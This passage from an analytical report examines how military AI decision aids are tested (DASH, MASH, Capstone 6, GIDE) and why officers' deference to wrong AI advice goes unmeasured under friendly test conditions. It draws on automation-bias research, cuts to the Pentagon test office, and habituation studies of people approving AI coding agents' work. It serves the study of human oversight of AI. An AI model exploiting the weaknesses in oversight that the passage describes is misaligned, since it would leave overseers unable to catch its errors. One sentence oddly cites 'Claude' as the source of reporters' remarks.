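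The War Zone mentions an older DARPA test in which at least one pilot turned off the AI assistant in his cockpit before it could help, because he was convinced it would put him in danger. This is a different kind of evidence because the pilot showed his distrust through his actions, though he may have been wrong about the assistant.

An operator's ability to reject a bad plan also depends on how well they know the problem. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programs, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting with narrow uses of AI, where operators have a good intuition for what the results should look like. In DASH 3, by contrast, operators' own plans failed about half the time, so they may have been poor judges of the software's plans, although checking a plan is often easier than writing one.

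This will matter more if the Air Force gives software a larger role. Ohlund described to AFCEA a future in which the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations, while a person makes "some final decisions". The person would then mainly contribute by noticing when the computer is wrong.

### The experiments of 2026 and the larger exercises

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three DASH functions in one experiment, MASH. The faster decisions that Host reported came from this experiment. According to Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, the operators were there to stress-test the software's logic and find its limitations, with the developers sitting behind them. Captain Adam Sochia said that a tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six, but his team had also had a week of practice.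 In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data were still being analyzed and that early trends showed faster decisions. Acceptance rates from MASH would need careful interpretation, because people whose job is to find faults probably check more closely than people who only want a plan.

Another DASH in July again compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' software, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for either. After each trial, operators and companies could see performance measurements, so that they could comment immediately on the technology's benefits. This helps developers, but it also gives operators a strong hint about the hoped-for result, the kind of cue Orne warned about. Ohlund said that future experiments would move beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous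 problems with no perfect answer.

Experiment 3, a smaller Air Force event in June 2025, had a design well suited to studying reliance. Targeting teams used an application built under the Maven Smart System. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* describes side-by-side comparisons between the courses of action that the AI suggested and those that operators devised. An operator who already has a plan can see at once where the AI's suggestion differs. AFCEA reported that the planners also scaled the scenario to focus more on the accuracy of recommendations than on their quantity. Counts of how often the plans differed, and of which plan the operators then chose, would be direct evidence about reliance.

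The Army worked on a much larger scale in Project Convergence, a series of field tests of new technology. *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence* (Heininger, 2025) reports that the March 2025 event, Capstone 5, included a "proof of principle" for a new command system, Next Generation Command and Control. In July 2026, about 10,000 soldiers used a prototype of that system at Capstone 6, at the National Training Center. They fought the center's resident regiment and simulated enemy forces. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that more than 100 assessors recorded the results.

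This opponent was more demanding than any described in the DASH accounts, but the organizers still controlled how hard the test became. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who directed the event, said in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that they "began to turn the dials up" as the division advanced. The simulation team also told Borgeson that it hoped to model non-kinetic effects, such as jamming and cyberattack, more fully by the next experiment.

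The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) presents Capstone 6 as a test of "decision speed at the operational level", but it includes no decision times and no comparison with a division using older systems. On July 29, the day the event ended, the Army announced that the system was ready to scale, which left little time to analyze what the assessors had recorded. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told reporters that "what really worked" was a shared picture of where friendly soldiers and the enemy were. He was praising a map, which a commander can rely on without accepting any advice from AI. Soldiers at Capstone 6 also tried an AI planner called COA-GPT. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), published during the event, states that the planner could cut planning from days or hours to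 seconds, but this is a design goal, not a result.

The Global Information Dominance Experiments connect forces and commands through shared data and AI tools. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office runs them as a recurring 90-day event, according to MeriTalk. A Pentagon statement carried by WeSalute describes a cycle of testing, measuring and improving, and says the sixth round drew on metrics from the fifth. Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the experiments, told Breaking Defense that difficult data integration happened behind the scenes while users were "just seeing the fruits". Hiding that work makes the software pleasant to use, but it could also make it harder for an officer to notice that a source behind a recommendation is out of date.

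Scarlet Dragon, the 18th Airborne Corps exercise series in which Maven developed, is still used to test the system, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. Maven appears to save a great deal of labor, based on Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's figures on staff size. But much besides Maven changed after 2003, and staff size does not measure how often a staff approves a wrong target.

The table sets out the main events. "Not reported" describes the public accounts, and the organizers may have measured more than they released.

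| Event | Participants and task | Comparison | Opponent | Measured | Results published | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Dragon, recurring | 18th Airborne Corps; finding and striking targets with Maven | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No acceptance rates reported | Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance |
| GIDE, recurring | Military users; sharing data and deciding across commands | Metrics from earlier rounds | Simulated scenarios; freedom not reported | Metrics not specified | No acceptance rates reported | WeSalute |
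| DASH 1, April 2025 | American and Canadian battle managers; choosing actions | Unaided run, done first | Simulated; freedom not reported | Speed, output, errors | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions; errors "on par" | Henley |
| Experiment 3, June 2025 | Targeting teams; choosing courses of action with Maven | Operators' own plans | Simulated; freedom not reported | Accuracy of recommendations | No acceptance rates reported | Air Force Research Laboratory |
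| DASH 2, July 2025 | Battle management crews; matching weapons to targets | Human-only crews | Simulated; freedom not reported | Speed, quantity, quality, workload | Under 10 seconds; 30 times more options; one algorithm 70 percent valid | Henley |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | American, Canadian and British operators; writing courses of action | Plans written by people | Simulated; freedom not reported | Speed, viability | Under 1 minute against 19; best tool 97 percent viable, people 48 | Henley |
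| MASH, May 2026 | Air Force and Space Force operators; all three DASH tasks | One captain's account of earlier work | Simulated; freedom not reported | Speed, number and quality of plans | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by that account | Henley |
| DASH, July 2026 | Air Force and Space Force crew; joint battle management | Baseline runs | Simulated; freedom not reported | Process metrics, workload | No figures | Henley |
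| Capstone 6, July 2026 | About 10,000 soldiers; fighting as a division | Not reported | Live regiment and simulated forces; organizers set the intensity | Assessors' data | No decision times or acceptance rates | Borgeson |

DASH 3 is the best documented of these events with allied participants. According to AI Spectrum India, the United Kingdom also tested its own AI tool, Air Power 4.0, in parallel with American systems at another Air Force event, Capstone 2025. Running two tools side by side can reveal where they disagree, which gives officers a reason to look more closely at both.

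### Finding faults with users

The organizers have a good answer to some of these criticisms. They hold early events to find problems in the software while it is still easy to change, and they want soldiers and developers in the same room for that reason. "We're gonna have some failures out here in the desert, and that's good," General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said of Capstone 6 in DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). He added that the Army would drop products that did not perform as advertised.

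Capstone 6 did reveal failures. Soldiers told DefenseScoop, whose reporter spent four days there, that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications did not display all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. AFCEA reported that officials were soon exploring new power equipment. Ellis called the system "ready, but not done".

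The Air Force events also led to changes. During DASH 1, developers improved the tools' interfaces after operators commented on them. In MASH, developers changed their tools in response to feedback, and the Air Force's research lead for the event reported more and better courses of action in the second week. At Capstone 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2025), the services found problems passing data to one another and worked on aligning the types of data they exchanged through Maven. The Pentagon created a spin-off series, GIDE X, specifically to deal with integration problems.

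These improvements can make an event worth its cost even if it proves nothing about trust. But software that changes from week to week is hard to evaluate, because the first week's results apply to a version no longer in use. The lessons also have to reach the people who need them. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation, and MeriTalk's coverage of the report noted limited awareness of lessons from experiments. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a way to share those lessons.

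Users find some faults much more easily than others. A soldier notices when an antenna overheats or a screen goes blank. A plan that assigns an infrared weapon to a target under cloud looks normal unless the reader knows about both the weather and the sensor. In the remarks reporters published, Claude did not say whether the DASH 2 crews caught such mistakes themselves or the evaluators found them afterwards.

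## How friendly test conditions hide deference

Officers who check a plan and officers who defer to it behave differently only when the plan is bad. If the software is nearly always right during a test, an observer will see very little of that difference, even with a record of every decision.

### What acceptance rates reveal

The simplest case is a choice between two options. A convoy can take a northern or a southern road, only one of them is safe, and an aid recommends one. Let *p* be the commander's unaided accuracy, the chance of picking the safe road without the aid, and let *d* be the chance that the commander defers. A commander who defers takes whichever road the aid recommends. A commander who does not defer works out the answer alone and accepts the recommendation only if it matches. Assume for now that *d* and *p* are independent, and that *p* is the same whether the advice is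 right or wrong. Then:

- chance of accepting correct advice = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*
- chance of accepting wrong advice = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)

The second formula ends in (1 − *p*) because there are only two roads, so a commander who decides alone and makes a mistake picks the same wrong road as the aid.

Suppose *p* is 0.9. The table compares a commander who defers 10% of the time with one who defers 60% of the time. Its last two rows use the hypothetical planner's reliability in the exercise and against decoys and jamming, respectively.

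| | Defers 10% of the time | Defers 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | 91% | 96% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 19% | 64% |
| Decides correctly when 29 of 30 recommendations are sound | 91% | 94% |
| Decides correctly when 20 of 30 are sound | 88% | 76% |

The commander who defers six times as much accepts correct advice only five percentage points more often. To tell the two commanders apart at the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, an observer would need to watch each of them handle roughly 400 correct recommendations or about 20 wrong ones.

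A high acceptance rate for correct advice is compatible with almost any amount of deference. A commander who never defers and is right 96 percent of the time accepts 96 percent of correct advice. So does a commander who defers 92 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. The first would accept 4 percent of wrong advice, and the second would accept 96 percent.

With an unaided baseline, an analyst knows *p* and can solve the first formula for *d*. But when *p* is 0.9, an error of one percentage point in the measured acceptance rate shifts the estimate of *d* by ten points. If the record includes wrong advice, the analyst can find *d* without a baseline by adding the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice and subtracting one. For the first commander in the table, 0.91 + 0.19 − 1 gives 0.1, the correct value. Researchers sometimes insert wrong recommendations on purpose for this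 reason.

The last two rows of the table are more troubling for anyone who judges a staff by its results. If the aid is right with probability *r*, the commander decides correctly with probability *dr* + (1 − *d*)*p*, so deferring improves the score whenever the aid is more reliable than the commander. The deferential commander does better in the exercise, so an organizer who ranked the two by score would pick the one who does much worse once the enemy starts to interfere.

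Deferring to a better adviser is sensible while the adviser stays better, so the scoring is not mistaken. In DASH 3, where the best tool far outscored people, an operator who could only defer or work alone would have done best by deferring every time. A commander might notice an aid getting worse and defer less, but a test in which the aid's reliability never drops gives no evidence about whether commanders would notice.

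### When the aid's hard cases are also hard for people

The assumption that *p* stays the same is often wrong. Fog and stale reports mislead people as well as software, and an enemy builds decoys to fool both. Suppose that unaided accuracy falls to 0.6 in the cases where the aid is wrong and stays at 0.9 elsewhere. The commander who defers 10 percent of the time now accepts 46 percent of the aid's wrong advice instead of 19, and the one who defers 60 percent of the time accepts 76 percent instead of 64. Both are in more danger, and they are harder to tell apart because the gap between them has shrunk from 45 percentage points to 30.

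With a very good decoy, unaided accuracy might fall to 0.2, and the two commanders would then accept 82 and 92 percent of wrong advice. An observer who saw the 82 percent figure might accuse the first commander of blind trust, even though that commander had examined the evidence carefully and been misled by it. The shortcut of adding the rates also fails. If unaided accuracy is 0.6 in the cases where the aid is wrong, the shortcut gives 0.37 for the first commander's deference, when the true figure is 0.1. Researchers can avoid this error by giving comparable officers the same cases without the aid, to learn how hard the bad cases are for a person.

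People may defer more to an aid when a task is harder. In the experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants classified shapes with a more reliable aid, a less reliable one or none. They were more likely to seek the aid's help on difficult tasks, and it influenced them more. Classifying shapes is very different from planning a battle, but if officers behave similarly, an exercise made of easy problems will understate deference on the hard problems, where it does most harm. A commander might defer 10 percent of the time on easy problems and 60 percent of the time on hard ones. An analyst who saw only the easy problems would predict that this commander accepts 19 percent of wrong advice. If the aid's errors fell among the hard problems, where unaided accuracy was 0.6, the true figure would be 76 percent.

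By contrast, when the errors are ones that any competent officer would catch, the rate at which a commander accepts wrong advice is close to *d*. If unaided accuracy on these errors is 0.99, the two commanders accept 11 and 60 percent of the wrong advice. The infrared weapon that a DASH 2 tool assigned under cloud might be an error of this kind for an experienced weapons officer but a hard case for a newcomer.

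Kahn and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by having participants answer before they saw any advice. This let them distinguish people who gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice from people who would have been wrong anyway. But someone who has already committed to an answer may defer less than a staff officer who sees the planner's proposal first.

Another approach is to record how often people check the automation. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* used a simulated command and control task. Participants picked the most dangerous enemy target and a friendly unit to engage it, either by hand, with automation that was always right, or with automation that was right 80 percent of the time. In the 80 percent condition, the researchers scored trials with correct advice separately from trials with incorrect advice. They also counted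 how often participants clicked on a window that let them verify the information, and asked how much they trusted the automation.

The study mainly concerned genetics, and linked variation in a gene for an enzyme that acts on dopamine to people's susceptibility to bias from computer advice. That association needs replication before anyone uses it to select officers, but the scoring method is useful even if replication fails. In the condition with perfect automation, which resembles a friendly exercise, clicks on the verification window could still distinguish participants who checked from those who did not. A command post could similarly record whether a staff officer opened the engineer reports before approving a route, although this would not show whether the officer read them.

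### What keeps advice right during a test

Several ordinary features of a test raise an aid's reliability. Clean data is probably the most common. The best tool in DASH 3 ran on clean data, whereas a headquarters at war receives reports that are late, duplicated or wrong. Communications also usually work during a test. An aid that loses its connection to a battalion may keep recommending routes and targets based on the battalion's last known position, and the recommendations will look as reliable as before.

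The targets are often familiar. If the simulated enemy uses vehicles that appeared in the software's training data, the task is easier than it would be against equipment that the enemy had modified or kept hidden. The simulated enemy may also make no attempt to deceive the software, whereas a real one can put out decoys, send false radio traffic, or learn which patterns the software detects and avoid them.

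Vendor engineers are often present too, as they were in MASH. They can restart a frozen feed or correct a bad setting, which keeps the advice accurate. They can also remove an error before any officer sees it, so the officers get no chance to catch it and the log of recommendations may not show it.

An aid that does well against each of these problems separately may not do well against all of them together. Suppose that bad data, broken links, unfamiliar targets, deception and the lack of an engineer each spoil 8 percent of an aid's recommendations, independently of one another. In a test with only one of these problems, the aid would be right 92 percent of the time, which most staffs would consider good. With all five, it would be right about 66 percent of the time. The true effects may be larger or smaller, and they may interact, since jamming can break a link and corrupt data at once.

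Developers have good reason to begin with friendly conditions, because if a new tool fails amid jamming, bad data and decoys, it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. Friendly conditions are a poor basis only for the later claim that officers will use the tool well in combat. Capstone 6 was less friendly in one respect, because connections dropped fairly often. Those interruptions could have provided evidence about deference if the assessors recorded what the aids recommended from stale data and what the staff did next.

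### The legal requirement for realistic testing

Congress has long worried that weapons pass easy tests and fail in war. In 1983 it created an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) attributes the decision to scandals that had exposed poor operational testing. It cites the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned during the Vietnam War, and the Sergeant York, an air defense gun that failed tests. The rifle is the clearer warning, because troops were already fighting with it when its faults became a scandal. But a rifle's failure is easier to notice than a decision aid's, because a soldier knows when a rifle has jammed.

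Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate initial production, the first limited run, until it has completed initial operational testing. The law defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "use in combat by typical military users". The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation must approve the test plan in writing beforehand, then report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is fit for combat. Congress must receive that report before the Pentagon decides whether to expand production.

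Two of the rules are relevant to the friendly conditions in AI experiments. First, the contractor's employees may not help conduct the test unless the Pentagon plans for them to help operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. A vendor's engineers can therefore take part only if they would also deploy with the headquarters, in which case their presence is realistic. Second, an assessment based only on computer modeling or simulation does not count as operational testing for the production decision. DASH and MASH were experiments for developing software, so these rules did not bind them and their results cannot replace an operational test.

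The law fits tanks and missiles better than decision aids. Its main restriction applies when a weapon moves to fuller production, but the Army can install planning software at every headquarters without a production line, and the developers may change the software a week later. The restriction covers only major weapon programs, and a planning tool may not belong to one. If the Pentagon puts a major program into operational use before the final production decision, the director must report as soon as practicable, but officers may already be using the system when the report arrives.

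### Guidance for testing AI

The test office addressed AI more directly in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. The manual covers AI-enabled systems, including software tools, on every acquisition pathway. It requires testers to use an independent dataset that shares no examples with the data used to build the model, and to keep that dataset from the developers. The dataset must represent real operations, include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Tests of survivability and lethality must also include attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoning its data or evading its sensors.

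These requirements would remove many of the conditions that keep advice correct in a demonstration. They would not by themselves measure deference, because testers could run the whole dataset through the model with no officer present. The manual separately tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions and whether they can "recognize and react to unexpected" behavior. It also calls for evidence about confidence between user and system. Its list of human factors does not specifically include how often users accept wrong advice, but a tester could measure this as part of testing reactions to unexpected behavior. The most direct way would be to have officers use the aid while it processes the erroneous inputs.

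As issued, the manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, and the test office said it would update the manual when procedures for testing them matured. It therefore does not cover planners built on large language models, even though they can produce a fluent and persuasive account of a bad course of action.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing done while a system is still in development. AI models can be sensitive to small changes in input, their outputs depend in complex ways on their training data, and developers change them quickly. According to the guidebook, these factors make it harder to generalize from particular tests, so a good result may not carry over to new conditions. The guidebook calls tests of calibrated trust and human-machine teaming critical, and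 it too leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI to a later edition.

Testing in practice has been narrower than this guidance. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testing has focused on the technology's performance and reliability and neglected how operators use it. Such a test can establish *r*, the aid's reliability, without providing any information about *d*.

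### The 2025 cuts at the test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 assigned military personnel. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), stated that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and argued that they slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also ordered the office's contractor support to end within seven days, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

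The office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defense official gave DefenseScoop a lower count at the time, of 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. Some posts later returned, and the figures in the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 posts in January 2026. The land warfare unit fell from 19 posts to four and regained only one, while the cyber unit fell from ten to five and then rose to nine. The reorganization also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

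The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programs left because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had canceled them, so not all of the drop is a loss of scrutiny. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on the middle tier pathway, a faster acquisition route that lets the services field new capabilities without many of the traditional steps. Staff at the office told GAO that the services could use this pathway to avoid some operational testing.

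GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but had left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. Staff said the office had lost expertise in areas including electronic warfare. That loss matters for decision aids because jamming is one of the most likely causes of wrong advice, and a tester who does not understand jamming is less likely to object when a test plan leaves it out. GAO described a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented weaknesses but did not identify a case in which that had happened.

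According to Military Times, Hegseth defended the wider policy in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is partly persuasive, because troops who wait years for a useful tool face danger in the meantime. It is weaker for a decision aid whose users have never had to reject its advice. If such an aid is fielded early, the military would discover users' deference in battle instead of in testing, which adds to the operational risk that Hegseth wanted to reduce.

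Congress has pushed back with limited success. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Congress also asked for an account of how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had missed the deadline and had still not supplied one by May 2026. In a separate review in December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, such as involving testers in acquisition strategies. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five, and rejected one. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats and critics of the cuts, wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not addressed any of them.

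They also complained in their letter that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the removal at the end of August. Those reports were one of the few places where an outsider could learn how realistic a weapon's tests had been. The Pentagon also had little capacity to oversee AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported in October that the office in charge of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February.

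## What short simulator sessions miss

A participant in a simulator study may use a decision aid for a single afternoon, whereas an officer at war could use one every day for months. Over those months the officer sees the aid succeed and fail, forms habits and gets tired, and the developers may change the software. Results from one afternoon apply to the later months only if none of these things changes how closely the officer checks the aid's advice.

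### How reliance changes with experience

Officers' trust in an AI aid plausibly changes in four steps. They begin cautiously, or use the aid eagerly because it is new. After a run of correct advice, they check it less. Then they notice a failure and lose trust. Some of that trust returns once the aid is right again.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested the later steps at the Berlin Institute of Technology with 88 engineering students. The students supervised a simulated life support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, and the students could call up tank levels and flow rates to check it before confirming. They had all learned to diagnose faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect. Half the students saw five correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end of the session,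 and the other half saw 20. Half of each group also saw a wrong diagnosis at the very start.

Trust ratings mostly changed as expected. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses and no early failure, trust rose for most of the session, then dropped slightly below its starting level after the wrong diagnosis at the end. Students who saw a failure at the start lost trust immediately, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that mistake.

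Students who had met an early failure checked the aid's answers more thoroughly throughout the session, although the trust questionnaires alone would have suggested that the failure's effect was wearing off. These students looked at 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for those who had not met an early failure. At the final wrong diagnosis, two of the 44 students with an early failure accepted the aid's answer, compared with nine of the 44 without one.

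A longer run of success did not make students more likely to accept bad advice. Among those who had not yet seen a failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 accepted it after 20. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other evidence does support that idea, at least for people who are busy. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied people who monitored automation while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting the automation's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both cases. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as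 well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Officers in a command post always have other work to do, so a simulator study that gives them only the planner may miss the problem however long it lasts.

Checking can also become a routine that no longer catches errors. Eleven of the Berlin students accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had called up every reading, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen, even though a log of their clicks would have suggested that they had checked carefully.

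The best supported part of the account is that trust falls after a noticed failure and then recovers slowly. Initial trust varies. The Berlin students rated the aid fairly highly after a short practice with it, while Lieutenant Nguyen went into DASH 3 as a skeptic. The growth of dependence also varies with the workload and probably with the person. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which reviews this research, describes evidence that people who get little feedback fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on AI too much or too little. Feedback is often poor in war. If the planner chooses the wrong road and a convoy arrives late, its commander may blame the traffic. Nobody then learns of the planner's mistake, so trust in the planner doesn't fall.

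### Why a session rarely contains an error

Suppose the hypothetical planner makes one bad recommendation in 200, and that its errors are independent. The chance that a session of *n* recommendations contains at least one error is then 1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ, which is about 18 percent for a session of 40 and about 14 percent for the 30 recommendations in the two-day exercise. Most sessions would therefore contain no bad advice for anyone to accept or reject. Researchers would need about 600 recommendations, or 15 sessions of 40, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error.

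An error this rare would still occur regularly in a busy headquarters. At 72 seconds per decision, the pace implied by the goal CSET described, an officer would handle 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and about two of them would be bad.

It is generous to assume that the planner's errors are independent, because a stale map or a jammed sensor can spoil many recommendations in a row. If errors came in runs of ten, at the same overall rate of one in 200, only about 2 percent of 40-recommendation sessions would contain any. Most officers would therefore see no errors, and the few who did would see a cluster of them.

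When a session contains no errors, the rule of three estimates how high the error rate, *e*, might still be. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent recommendations is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, and the upper 95 percent confidence limit is the value of *e* that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. For 40 recommendations the rule gives 7.5 percent, and the exact figure is 7.2 percent. A planner that makes no mistakes in a session of that length could still be wrong 14 times as often as the one in this example.

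Pooling sessions adds evidence slowly. Twenty sessions of 40 recommendations each would contain four errors on average. Even if the staffs caught all four, their true miss rate could still be about 50%, by the same calculation.

### When a study contains too many errors

Researchers can avoid sessions in which the aid makes no errors by inserting errors on purpose, usually far more often than the aid would make them in service. But people look harder for things they often find, so participants may check the aid more closely in the simulator than they would in service.

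The best evidence comes from visual search, where people miss more targets when targets are rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, the miss rate in an artificial baggage screening task quadrupled when the share of trials with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. It adds that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. In a study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, people playing a search game spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The planner's assumed error rate of 0.5 percent lies between those two frequencies.

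Psychologists have offered several explanations for why people miss rare targets. One is that searchers get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, which reports an experiment where 60 people searched for targets that appeared on either 10 or 50 percent of trials. Both explanations suggest that participants will look better in a short, eventful session than they really are, since they have little time to form the habit or get bored.

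If officers missed 10 percent of bad plans in a study where half the plans were bad, a four-fold increase would mean missing 40 percent when one plan in 100 was bad. That exact figure is unlikely to hold, because finding a flaw in a plan requires comparing it with other information and reasoning about it, which is very different from spotting a knife in a bag. But officers would probably still miss a larger share of bad plans when such plans are rare, because an officer who has almost never found one has little reason to expect one. This effect also matters for interpreting any acceptance data from DASH 2, where frequent invalid recommendations would have kept crews suspicious.

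A study full of seeded errors could make officers look both better at catching bad advice and less willing to use good advice than they would be in service. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, such as making people search in pairs or slowing their responses. The only one that helped people detect rare targets was to add bursts of trials with frequent targets and tell people how they had done. It also led them to report more targets that were not there. Officers who see many seeded errors might similarly reject sound plans that they would have accepted in an ordinary week.

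### What failures in training teach

An army could use this effect by letting officers experience the aid's failures during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested a version of this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using the same kind of spacecraft simulation. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions, and warned them all that the aid could fail. During training, the aid then worked perfectly for half the students and failed to report two of ten faults for the other half.

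In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. Experiencing two failures helped students far more than the warning did. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the rates were 22.2 percent for the warned group and 18.2 percent for the other, because the warned group had by then experienced a miss too.

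The training did not protect students against wrong diagnoses. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74 percent of the students accepted its diagnosis, in almost equal numbers from both groups. The students had learned to watch for faults that the aid failed to report, which reduces errors of omission, but they trusted what it did report as much as before. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, by contrast, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention to the system when the aid reported nothing. Reichenbach's results also fit this pattern, since the early failure that protected students there was a wrong diagnosis, the same kind of error they faced at the end.

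Research on rare targets is consistent with this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that adding known targets ("probes") throughout a search task, with feedback, reduced misses. When people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it had appeared among the probes.

This suggests that headquarters officers who practice on a planner's bad routes may get better at checking routes but still fail to check a valley that the planner's output doesn't mention. Training would have to cover each important type of failure, and the enemy may cause one that nobody has practiced.

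These experiments also make the warm-up before a simulator study important. What happens in practice determines whether officers enter the main session having already seen the aid make a mistake and learned from it. In Reichenbach's experiment, this went with a more than fourfold difference in how often people accepted a wrong answer. Researchers who report only the main session leave out whether the aid failed during practice.

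### Studies that follow users for months

The most detailed recent evidence on long-term users comes from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents in public projects, 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Between the first tenth and the last tenth, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent.

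The reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The changes submitted for review had not become smaller. Nor had the reviewers become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the first half of 2025.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers often comment to point out a problem, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments, even if people read every line as closely as before. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it had. Among individual reviewers, 52 percent became more approving,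 28 percent became less so, and the rest did not change.

Software updates complicate any long study of this kind. An officer who learned in March that an AI planner was bad at river crossings may be wrong by May if an update has fixed the problem. A researcher who sees the officer checking the planner's work less often cannot tell whether the officer has grown careless or noticed the improvement.

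A study by the AI company Anthropic measured reliance differently, by how often users let its coding agent, Claude Code, act without approving each step. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share had passed 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. Some of the change may also reflect who kept using the agent, since people who distrusted it were less likely to reach 750 sessions.

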